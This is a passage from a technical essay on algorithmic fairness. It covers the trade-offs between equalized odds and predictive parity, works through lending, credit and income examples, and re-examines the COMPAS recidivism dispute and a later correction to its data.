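If the base rates are equal, any classifier that passes equalized odds also passes predictive parity, because its table of results has the same proportions for both groups. The reverse is true only if the predictions carry some information. The lottery that picked 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 passed predictive parity but fails equalized odds, because its TPRs are 95% and 5%.

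Constant classifiers fall outside the proof because one of their predictive values is undefined. A university that selects everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 100% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds, but it has no FOR because it rejects nobody. It still fails predictive parity, since its PPVs equal the base rates of 40% and 60%. A university that selects nobody has no PPV in either group, so it could pass an audit that compares only PPVs.

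When outcomes have more than two values, an imperfect classifier can pass both tests, as in this example adapted from Benger and Ligett. Students take three exams. Those in one group pass each exam with probability one half, and those in the other with probability one quarter, independently each time. The outcome is the exact set of exams a student passes, and the prediction is only the number passed. Equalized odds holds because the set determines the number. Predictive parity holds because students who pass the same number of exams are equally likely to have passed any particular set, whichever group they are in. For example, among those who pass two exams, each of the three possible pairs has a probability of one third in both groups. The prediction therefore keeps all the information about a student's group that the outcome contains. The output disparity still equals the disparity in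 outcomes, at 34 points, as it must whenever both tests hold.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova derived the conflict from a single equation, which also covers her weaker version of predictive parity (equal PPV alone). With p for a group's base rate and FNR for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, it is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting true and false positives. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group are true positives. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share who are false positives, and dividing by 1 − p, the share with a negative outcome, gives the false positive rate.

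In the Florida court data that Chouldechova used, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that a classifier had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both. Its false positive rates would have to be

- Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 = 45%
- white defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 = 28%.

A developer could equalize the false positive rates at 28% without changing the PPV, but the classifier would then flag only 40% of Black reoffenders, compared with 65% of white ones. At least one error rate must differ between the groups, though the developer can choose which.

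The equation allows one exception, a PPV of 100%, which makes the FPR zero whatever the base rate. A university that selected half of the future graduates in each group and nobody else would have equal PPVs, TPRs and FPRs. Its FORs would still differ, at 25% in group 0 and 43% in group 1, so it would fail full predictive parity. If equalized odds is instead weakened to equal opportunity, a classifier can pass both that test and full predictive parity only if it misses no graduates, leaving aside reversed labels.

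### The theorem for scores

The best-known impossibility theorem concerns scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative outcome do too.

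They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Let x be the average score of people with the negative outcome and y the average score of those with the positive outcome. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. For each group z, therefore,

(1 − pz)x + pz·y = pz, or x(1 − pz)/pz = 1 − y.

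The right-hand side of the second equation is the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the left-hand side can be the same for both only if x is 0, which makes y equal to 1. Since scores range from 0 to 1, everyone must then have exactly the right score. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges who estimate risks themselves as much as to software.

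The two balance conditions are weaker than equalized odds, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, note that researchers use "equalized odds" for both conditions, and also for equal error rates at one threshold. They give an example in which the positives in one group score 1/3 and 2/3, the only positive in the other scores 1/2, and all negatives score 1/5. The averages match, but a threshold of 0.4 misses half of the positives in the first group and none in the second.

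Calibration is also stricter than predictive parity, so the theorem does not cover every score that passes predictive parity. Nielsen and Stewart describe a score that gives 0.8 to every positive and 0.75 to every negative. It passes both tests in full even when base rates are unequal, but they do not count it as perfect because the numbers are wrong. Still, a threshold between 0.75 and 0.8 would predict every outcome correctly.

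### How large the violations must be

Auditors rarely insist on exact equality, so the size of the conflict matters more in practice than its existence. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score that nearly meets their conditions must come from a setting with nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact sum. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is

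a1·ΔPPV + a0·ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR)(b1·ΔTPR + b0·ΔFPR) = MSE × (g1 − g0).

Each Δ is group 1's rate minus group 0's, and PPV and FOR without a Δ are rates for the two groups combined. The weights a and b are larger where there are more people and a more even mix of the groups. MSE is the mean squared error after replacing each prediction with the overall outcome rate among people who receive it. g1 is group 1's share of the people with the positive outcome, and g0 is its share of those with the negative outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

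Classifiers A and B have the same budget because their combined tables are identical. The MSE is 0.16, and group 1 makes up 60% of graduates and 40% of the rest, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. Classifier A spends all of it on unequal error rates, and classifier B all of it on unequal reliability. The university could also divide it by using classifier B for a random 62.5% of students and classifier A for the others:

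| | Classifier A | Mixture | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in PPV and in FOR | 0 | 8.3 points | 13.0 points |
| Gap in TPR and in FPR | 22.2 points | 8.3 points | 0 |
| Violation of predictive parity | 0 | 0.007 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Violation of equalized odds | 0.053 bits | 0.007 bits | 0 |
| Output disparity | 33.3 points | 20 points | 12 points |

The mixture fails both tests by 8.3 points, and its output disparity equals the base-rate gap. All three classifiers are right 80% of the time.

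The two rows in bits use Benger and Ligett's measure. It defines the violation of predictive parity as the information the group adds about the outcome once the prediction is known, and the violation of equalized odds as the information the group adds about the prediction once the outcome is known. The first violation minus the second always equals the information the outcome provides about the group minus the information the prediction provides about the group.

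Benger and Ligett also proved that if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide, the lowest achievable violations form a convex curve. Accepting a small violation of one test can then greatly reduce the violation of the other. Moving from classifier A to the mixture removes 86% of the violation of equalized odds but adds a violation of predictive parity 40% as large as classifier B's. But both violations are averages, so a severe problem in a very small group barely affects them.

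Benger and Ligett's relation implies that when predictive parity holds exactly, the violation of equalized odds equals the increase in disparity, which is how much more the prediction reveals about the group than the outcome does. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) uses the same relation to show that this violation can never exceed the information the prediction reveals about the group. The classifier with ε = 0.1 reveals about 0.71 bits, compared with 0.03 for the outcome, so it violates equalized odds by about 0.68 bits.

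More accurate predictions ease the conflict by reducing the total violation. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data with increasing numbers of features, the total violation fell in line with the mean squared error. Methods meant to make the models fairer tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and also raised the total. Elzayn and Goldin also cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that allowing small violations often makes it possible to approximately satisfy several tests together. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in the identity, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

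An institution can also apply the two requirements at different stages. Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the university example, the scores for the three bands are calibrated, and the lottery for the middle band makes the decisions satisfy equalized odds. The decisions still fail predictive parity, with PPVs of 61% and 78%, so an officer who sees only who was selected knows less than one who also sees the scores.

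### Spanning, a weaker form of calibration

Nielsen and Stewart assume equalized odds and look for a part of calibration that is compatible with it. One candidate is the guarantee that the groups' average scores differ by exactly the base-rate gap. Even this guarantee is too strong, because under the balance conditions the averages differ by (y − x) times the gap. The guarantee therefore requires y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

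A proposed condition called Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a quarter of a group reoffends and every member has a score above 0.25, the score overestimates the group's risk and fails the condition. Every calibrated score meets it, because the average score in each group equals the base rate.

Spanning is compatible with equalized odds, but it is a very weak condition for yes-or-no predictions. Any classifier that gives both predictions to both groups satisfies it, because each group then has scores of 0 and 1, and every base rate lies between them. Classifier B therefore passes, although its favourable predictions are less reliable for group 0. The almost maximally disparate classifier with ε = 0.1 also passes, so any protection against amplification has to come from equalized odds.

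Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and present it only as one necessary condition among others. In response to the worry that a developer could easily game it, they argue that guaranteeing equalized odds as well would require knowing people's outcomes in advance. That is true of exact equality in a small population, but in a large one, a coin flip that predicts nothing satisfies both Spanning and equalized odds almost perfectly.

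### When people respond to the classifier

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who choose their behaviour knowing how a classifier will judge it, such as taxpayers deciding whether to comply. Complying costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r. Complying raises the chance of that decision from FPR to TPR, so the person complies if

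c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this limit, and an institution can change it by changing the stakes, r. Penn and Patty first equalize the groups' error rates by randomizing some decisions, as Hardt and colleagues did. They then set the stakes so that equal shares of both groups comply. When the error rates and base rates are both equal across groups, the classifier passes both tests. They prove that this is always possible in their model without discouraging compliance, if the stakes can differ between groups.

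Whether the stakes have to differ depends on the costs. Penn and Patty give three examples with normally distributed costs:

| Mean cost (standard deviation), groups X and Y | Compliance without incentives | Stakes needed | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | higher for Y | 50% in both |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | equal | 84% in both |
| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | equal but negative | 16% in both |

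In the first example, complying is harder throughout group Y, so equal stakes can never produce equal compliance. If TPR − FPR is 0.6, equal compliance requires a favourable decision to be worth more to members of group Y, by about 1.67 standard deviations of costs. In the second example, strong incentives raise compliance to the same level in both groups. In the third, equal stakes produce equal compliance only if the institution punishes people for a "favourable" decision. Few institutions would want to do this, and it reduces compliance in both groups.

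Penn and Patty's result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it relies on the exception for equal base rates. They show a way to make base rates equal, but this requires attaching different consequences to the same decision. Income-scaled fines already do something similar, but an institution would also need to know how costs are distributed in each group. The model suits continuing choices such as tax compliance. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history, which nobody can change in response to a classifier.

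### Whether the conflict favours equalized odds

Yeom and Tschantz argue that because equalized odds conflicts with predictive parity and calibration, their results on amplification are "an argument for the use of equalized odds". This inference depends on several premises, some less certain than others.

When records are accurate and base rates differ between groups, every imperfect yes-or-no classifier that passes predictive parity amplifies the disparity. Anyone determined to avoid amplification must therefore give up predictive parity, whether or not they care about equal error rates. This argument against predictive parity does not depend on the impossibility theorem.

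When two classifiers are judged against the same records, the one that passes equalized odds never has a larger output disparity than the one that passes predictive parity, even if the records are inaccurate, because the recorded gap lies between their disparities. The accuracy of the records matters only for the further claim that equalized odds prevents amplification altogether.

The step from rejecting predictive parity to adopting equalized odds is weaker, because there are other options. The mixture of classifiers A and B fails both tests without amplifying the disparity, and it would pass the α-disparity test with α = 1. Yeom and Tschantz note that this test allows more useful classifiers than equalized odds does, since the most useful decision rule is often a single threshold, which generally produces unequal error rates. Amplification is a reason to cap the output disparity, but preferring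 equalized odds to a plain cap requires a separate reason to care about error rates.

As an objection to calibration, the argument also needs a premise about how people use the scores. An institution could keep calibrated scores and avoid amplifying the disparity between groups by replacing the threshold with a weighted lottery.

The remaining premise is that avoiding amplification matters more than having predictions that mean the same thing for every group. Yeom and Tschantz did not try to prove this. They chose a criterion based on selection rates and left future work to find a criterion and assumptions that would favour predictive parity in the same way.

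## What happens when an algorithm is made to satisfy predictive parity

An institution that has to satisfy predictive parity will look for the most profitable or most accurate rule that does so. It has no reason to build the almost maximally disparate classifier from Yeom and Tschantz's proof. Three groups of researchers have worked out what the institution's rule looks like. It usually widens the output disparity, and it sometimes rejects the strongest candidates in a group in favour of weaker ones.

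### Why the best rule may select the weakest candidates

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) considers a decision-maker who knows each person's probability of the positive outcome. In one example, a bank earns 7 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 3 if not. A loan to someone who repays with probability p has an expected profit of 7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3, so a bank without constraints lends to everyone with p above 0.3.

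Suppose a regulator then requires equal PPV, which is only half of predictive parity. If the PPV is v in both groups, the average profit per loan is 10v − 3, whoever the borrowers are. For any given v, the bank therefore earns most by making as many loans as it can while keeping the average repayment rate at v. How it does this depends on the group's base rate:

- If v is above the base rate, the bank has to leave out weak applicants to raise the average. It makes the most loans with a lower limit, lending to everyone above some threshold.
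- If v is below the base rate, the bank has to leave out strong applicants to bring the average down. It makes the most loans with an upper limit, lending to everyone below some threshold.

The bank then compares the possible values of v and picks the most profitable one.

In a small example, group 0 has 2,000 applicants, half with an 80% chance of repaying and half with a 40% chance. Group 1 has 100 applicants, 60 with an 80% chance and 40 with a 60% chance. The base rates are therefore 60% for group 0 and 72% for group 1. The expected profit on a loan is 5 for an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, 3 for one with a 60% chance and 1 for one with a 40% chance.

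| Rule | PPV, groups 0 and 1 | Loans, group 0 | Loans, group 1 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 60% and 72% | 2,000 | 100 | 6,420 |
| Refuse 750 of group 0's weaker applicants | 72% in both | 1,250 | 100 | 5,670 |
| Lend only to applicants with an 80% chance | 80% in both | 1,000 | 60 | 5,300 |
| Refuse group 1's 60 strongest applicants | 60% in both | 2,000 | 40 | 6,120 |

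The last rule is the most profitable one with equal PPV. Under it, the bank refuses 60 people in group 1 who have an 80% chance of repaying, while lending to 1,000 people in group 0 who have a 40% chance. Because group 1 is so small, the bank loses less by refusing group 1's best applicants than by refusing the weaker applicants in group 0. The constraint has turned equal selection rates into a gap of 60 percentage points, with the lower rate in the group that is more likely to repay. Comparing FORs would not help an auditor, because the bank rejects nobody in group 0 and the group's FOR is therefore undefined.

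Software that maximizes profit subject to equal PPV would choose this rule, though a loan officer would probably notice that something was wrong. Banning upper limits would not restore equal selection rates, because the bank would then choose the second rule in the table, which has a disparity of 37.5 points in the other direction.

### Selection rates before and after

Baumann and colleagues also simulated three larger populations, in which repayment probabilities range from 0 to 1. They report the best thresholds but not the selection rates, which follow from the distributions they used:

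| Population | Selected without the constraint, groups 0 and 1 | Output disparity | Selected with equal PPV, groups 0 and 1 | Output disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nearly equal base rates (58% and 60%) | 85% and 92% | 6 points | 88% and 89% | 1 point |
| 2: unequal base rates (39% and 60%) | 65% and 92% | 26 points | 41% and 99.8% | 59 points |
| 3: as 2, but group 1 is a tenth the size of group 0 | 65% and 92% | 26 points | 53% and 88% | 35 points |

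Whether the disparity narrows or widens depends on which group starts with the lower PPV. In the first population, group 1 has the lower PPV, so the bank becomes stricter with group 1 and more lenient with group 0, which narrows the disparity. In the second, group 0 has the lower PPV, so the bank raises group 0's threshold from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowers group 1's to 0.08, which widens the disparity. Baumann and colleagues expect the second pattern to be common in practice, because if the two distributions have similar shapes, the group with the lower base rate tends to have the lower PPV under a single threshold.

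In the third population, the best rule for group 1 is an upper limit. The bank refuses everyone in that group whose chance of repaying is above 84%. These people make up 12% of the group, and on average 90% of them would repay.

The constraint can also hurt a disadvantaged group when selection is unwelcome. Baumann and colleagues used court data collected to study the COMPAS risk score to model a judge who gives ten times as much weight to releasing a future reoffender as to detaining someone who would not reoffend. Their rounded figures imply that the best unconstrained rule detains about 94% of white defendants and 97% of other defendants. The best rule with equal PPV detains about 71% of white defendants and nearly all the others.

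### When threshold rules remain optimal

Zeng and colleagues found a condition under which equal PPV doesn't lead to such results. If every group's PPV under the best unconstrained rule is at least as high as the highest group base rate, then every optimal rule with equal PPV selects the most promising people in each group, though the thresholds may differ between groups.

This condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the unconstrained threshold, because the people above a threshold have an average chance at least as high as the threshold itself. So it is likely to hold where mistaken selections are very harmful, or where few people have the positive outcome. It fails in the small lending example, where lending to everyone gives group 0 a PPV of 60%, below group 1's base rate of 72%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it also fails in Baumann and colleagues'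 second population, where the best rule still uses lower limits.

A second theorem covers a large majority and a small, better-qualified minority. If the majority's PPV under the unconstrained rule is below the minority's base rate, and the majority is large enough, no threshold rule is optimal. "Large enough" means a share of the population above

2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂),

where δ₂ is the share of the majority whose chances are more than δ₁ above the unconstrained threshold but below the threshold that would raise the majority's PPV to the minority's base rate. This bound is very cautious. For Baumann and colleagues' third population it works out at about 99.6%, yet the bank already refuses its best applicants in the minority when the majority makes up 91% of the population.

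Both papers describe the result as unfairness within a group, meaning that the rule rejects one person while selecting another from the same group who has a lower chance of the positive outcome. Comparing group averages cannot reveal this, because different sets of people can have the same average.

Zeng and colleagues built their condition into an algorithm, FairBayes-DPP. It first estimates each person's probability with an ordinary machine-learning model and checks whether the data meet the condition. If the condition fails, they recommend considering another fairness test. Otherwise, the algorithm tries a range of thresholds for one group, finds the thresholds that give the other groups the same PPV, and keeps the combination with the lowest total penalty for errors.

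The algorithm loses little accuracy. On more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, it reduced the gap in PPV between men and women for the label "attractive" from 0.169 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%. Of the 27 labels considered, only "young" violated the condition.

Meeting the condition rules out upper limits, but the output disparity can still grow. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, 20% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group have the positive outcome. They do not report selection rates, but their model implies that the most accurate unconstrained rule selects 6% of the larger group and 68% of the smaller one, while the most accurate rule with equal PPV selects about 2% and 71%. The disparity grows from 61 to 69 percentage points, while accuracy falls only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

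### Finding a PPV and FOR that both groups can reach

Full predictive parity also requires both groups to have the same false omission rate (FOR). Except with degenerate classifiers or reversed labels, their shared positive predictive value (PPV) must then be higher than both base rates. This rules out the upper limits, but it can create a milder kind of unfairness within groups.

Benger and Ligett first work out which pairs of PPV and FOR each group can reach, assuming that the scores are calibrated within groups and take a limited number of values. For a given selection rate, the best pair has the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. A rule reaches it by selecting people from the highest score downwards, with a lottery at the last score if there are not enough places for everyone. A rule can reach worse pairs at the same selection rate by deciding some cases at random. The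 attainable pairs therefore fill a region between the best pairs and the point where PPV and FOR both equal the base rate and the prediction carries no information.

A classifier passes predictive parity only if its pair lies in both groups' regions. At any PPV, each group has a lowest attainable FOR, and the common FOR cannot be below the higher of the two. The three bands of students from the earlier example show how this works:

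| Common PPV | Lowest FOR, group 0 | Lowest FOR, group 1 | Lowest common FOR | Accuracy | Output disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 68% | 53 points |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% | 50 points |
| 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 67% | 53 points |

At a PPV of 0.65, group 0 limits how low the shared FOR can be. The university could achieve an FOR of 0.20 in group 1, but it has to make worse decisions there to match group 0. At a PPV of 0.75, group 1 is the limiting group, so the university has to make worse decisions in group 0. The two limits are equal at a PPV of 0.70, which gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies predictive parity.

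Benger and Ligett prove that the best classifier that passes the test lies on the boundary of the overlap between the two regions, whatever the relative weight of the two types of error. Their algorithm follows this boundary from one end to the other. Each group's boundary consists of a limited number of simple curves, and a curve from one group crosses a curve from the other at most twice, so the algorithm can find the exact optimum by solving quadratic equations.

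The university example is unusually favorable because the best point lies on both groups' boundaries. Usually it lies on only one, and the other group gets a worse rule than its scores allow. Baumann and colleagues had already proved that optimal rules under full predictive parity generally create unfairness within all but one of the groups. Adding groups shrinks the overlap and may eliminate it.

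### The credit-score experiment

Benger and Ligett applied their algorithm to the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, for white and Black borrowers only. Not defaulting is the positive outcome. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines default in these data as failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on at least one account within the following 18 to 24 months.

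The experiment compares the most accurate rule without a fairness constraint, which selects everyone with at least a 50% chance of not defaulting, with the most accurate rule that passes predictive parity. Benger and Ligett do not report selection rates or base rates. According to *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), however, 76.0% of the white borrowers and 33.8% of the Black borrowers in these data did not default. Together with the published PPVs and FORs, these base rates determine the remaining figures:

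| | No constraint: white | No constraint: Black | Predictive parity: white | Predictive parity: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| FOR | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Selection rate | 78.9% | 31.9% | 77.6% | 15.3% |
| TPR | 94.5% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy | 88.7% | 84.4% | 87.9% | 78.8% |

Predictive parity widens the output disparity from 47 to 62 points, compared with a base-rate gap of 42. It halves the selection rate of Black borrowers and barely changes that of white borrowers. Overall accuracy falls only from 88.2% to 86.8%, which hides a loss of more than five points for Black borrowers. (Weighting the accuracies in the table by the group sizes in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021), 133,165 white and 18,274 Black borrowers, reproduces both overall figures.)

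Raising the PPV of Black borrowers from 0.79 to 0.91 means rejecting those whose chances of repaying are good but not excellent. The rule that passes the test rejects about 3,000 Black borrowers whom the unconstrained rule would have selected, and two-thirds of them would have repaid. Rejecting them also raises the group's FOR, as the test requires.

The algorithm still uses a threshold for Black borrowers but not for white borrowers, because white borrowers could have had a better pair of PPV and FOR. One way to match the common pair is to decide roughly 3% of white borrowers' cases by lottery, with a 78% chance of selection. A few white borrowers with excellent scores would not be selected, but Black borrowers bear most of the harm. Since they make up only 12% of the sample, worse decisions about them have little effect on overall accuracy.

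These figures do not describe actual lending. The unconstrained rule gives equal weight to rejecting a borrower who would have repaid and accepting one who defaults, while the lender modelled by Hardt and colleagues required an 82% chance of not defaulting. A different threshold would change the size of the effect and might change its direction.

### The income experiment

Benger and Ligett also tested the whole process, including training and calibration, on Californian census data. A model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the algorithm then enforced predictive parity between men and women. The table gives averages over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets:

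| | No constraint: men | No constraint: women | Predictive parity: men | Predictive parity: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| FOR | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

Average accuracy fell from 0.8190 to 0.8167. The classifier did not satisfy predictive parity exactly, because the scores were only approximately calibrated on new data, but the average gaps in PPV and FOR were both below half a percentage point. Benger and Ligett prove that neither gap can exceed twice the largest calibration error.

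They report neither base rates nor selection rates for this experiment, so the size of the output disparity is unknown, but its change can be estimated. A group's selection rate is its base rate minus its FOR, divided by the difference between its PPV and its FOR. That difference is about 0.62 for both sexes, before and after, so the change in selection rate barely depends on the base rate. Predictive parity raises men's selection rate by about 3 points and lowers women's by about 2.5. If the model already selected men more often, the disparity grows by 5 to 6 points, to about 1.6 times the base-rate gap.

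### Staying as close as possible to equalized odds

Many classifiers can satisfy predictive parity on the same data, and some violate equalized odds more than others. Benger and Ligett's algorithm can also search for the one of these with the smallest violation. They measure the violation by comparing each group's TPR and FPR with the rates for the whole population and averaging the differences over everyone. The classifier with the smallest violation also lies on the boundary of the overlap, so the same search finds it.

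For the credit scores, this classifier has a PPV of 0.93 and an FOR of 0.26. Its accuracy is 86.6%, slightly below the 86.8% of the most accurate passing classifier. Its violation of equalized odds is 0.070, barely lower than that classifier's violation of about 0.071. The rule without a constraint has a violation of only 0.038.

Creditworthy Black borrowers fare worse. Their TPR falls from 41% to 32%, while that of white borrowers falls from 93% to 91%. The average violation still goes down slightly because the gap in FPR narrows from 26 to 21 points. Black borrowers who do not default are only 4% of the sample, so even a large drop in their TPR barely affects the average. The output disparity rises to 63 points.

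A decision-maker who wanted to protect this group would have to give its error rates more weight or cap the gap in TPR. Under predictive parity, either step can do only a little, because the difference between PPV and FOR determines the output disparity, and the scores limit that difference.

### The need for group data

All the optimal rules above use a person's group when making the decision, either to choose a threshold or to set the odds of a lottery. Many institutions lack this information or face legal uncertainty about using it. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 400 variations of models and fairness methods on ten data sets and found that predictive parity was hard to achieve without group data. Methods that used group data only during training helped considerably.

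Their study measured the reliability of scores by the largest calibration error in any group. A company that followed their advice could therefore still fail predictive parity once it applied a threshold to the scores.

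## What audits of real systems show

The best-known dispute over the two tests concerns the COMPAS risk score. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared error rates in its investigation *Machine Bias* and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied by comparing predictive values and concluded that the score was not biased. Both sides used the same public records, so anyone can repeat their calculations and work out how far COMPAS widened the gap between the groups.

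### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses data from Broward County, Florida, where most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail. COMPAS turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. A defendant counted as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count.

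COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica combined medium and high into one category, "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook that reproduces ProPublica's counts exactly, calls this cutoff arbitrary. It gives the following table:

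| | Black: re-arrested | Black: not | Black: total | White: re-arrested | White: not | White: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 1,522 | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

All the rates in the dispute come from these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
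|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 points |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |
| FOR | 35.0% | 28.8% | 6.1 points |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 points |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |

ProPublica relied on the last two rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

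Northpointe relied on the PPV and FOR rows in its reply, which had "predictive parity" in the title. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which is similar for the two groups, at 64% and 67%.

COMPAS comes close to passing the weaker version of predictive parity, which compares only PPVs. The PPV gap of 3.8 points is just within the margin of error for samples of this size. COMPAS fails the full version because the FOR gap of 6.1 points is nearly twice its margin of error.

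COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants when measured by error rates but slightly lenient toward them when measured by reliability, since they were re-arrested more often than white defendants with the same label.

ProPublica also ran a regression to answer the objection that the groups differ in other ways. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after controlling for age, sex, prior crimes and later recidivism. Like equalized odds, the regression compares defendants with the same outcome, but with more controls, so it could not have persuaded someone who thought predictive values were the right comparison.

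### From 12 points to 24

The recorded gap in recidivism was 12 percentage points, and the gap in higher-risk ratings was 24. With ProPublica's cutoff, COMPAS therefore doubled the recorded disparity.

This is disparity amplification in Yeom and Tschantz's sense unless the gap between the groups' actual reoffending rates was at least 24 points, twice the recorded gap of 12. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the actual gap is smaller than 12 points and the amplification is worse.

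A classifier that passes predictive parity has a disparity equal to the base-rate gap divided by PPV − FOR. For COMPAS, the average PPV of the two groups is about 0.61 and the average FOR about 0.32. If both groups had had these values, the disparity would have been 12.1 / 0.29, or about 41 points. Equalized odds would have had the opposite effect. The table compares the actual ratings with what each test would imply if both groups had the average of their present rates:

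| | Black defendants rated higher risk | White defendants rated higher risk | Output disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as it was | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| Predictive parity (PPV 0.61, FOR 0.32) | 67.0% | 25.6% | 41.4 points |
| Equalized odds (TPR 0.62, FPR 0.34) | 48.5% | 45.2% | 3.4 points |

The actual disparity is well below 41 points because COMPAS's labels were not equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Of the 12.1-point gap in recidivism, 7.0 points correspond to the higher share of Black defendants with a higher-risk label. The other 5.1 points arise because Black defendants were re-arrested more often than white defendants with the same label. Under predictive parity, the difference in label rates would have to account for the whole gap.

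A county could move towards predictive parity by lowering the cutoff for Black defendants and raising it for white defendants. Rating more Black defendants with middling scores as higher risk would lower both their positive predictive value (PPV) and their false omission rate (FOR), and the higher cutoff for white defendants would raise both of theirs. If judges detained everyone rated as higher risk, fully meeting Northpointe's standard would mean jailing more Black defendants and fewer white ones.

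These calculations depend on the cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk, instead of about twice as likely. Judges also see the score and make their own decisions, so the 24-point gap in ratings may differ from the gap in detention.

### An error in the data set

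Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, pointed out a serious mistake in the ProPublica data, which researchers had been using for three years. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two years. ProPublica correctly dropped the later defendants who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

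The extra recidivists affect any figure that depends on the proportion of recidivists in the data, including the base rates, PPV and FOR. They cannot change the FPR, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. They barely change the TPR, because COMPAS had given them much the same scores as the other recidivists. Barenstein published corrected rates and group sizes, from which the selection rates follow:

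| | Original: Black | Original: white | Corrected: Black | Corrected: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% | 57% | 32% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% | 72% | 51% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |

The amplification survives the correction. The base-rate gap becomes 12.6 points and the output disparity 24.7, so the ratio is still about two.

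The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's criticism. The error rates ProPublica criticised barely change, but the gap in PPV grows from 4 points to 6, a gap too large to attribute to chance. COMPAS therefore fails even the weaker version of predictive parity in the corrected data. Northpointe used ProPublica's files for its reply and also missed the mistake. Chouldechova's calculations used the inflated base rates too, but her argument requires only that the rates differ between groups.

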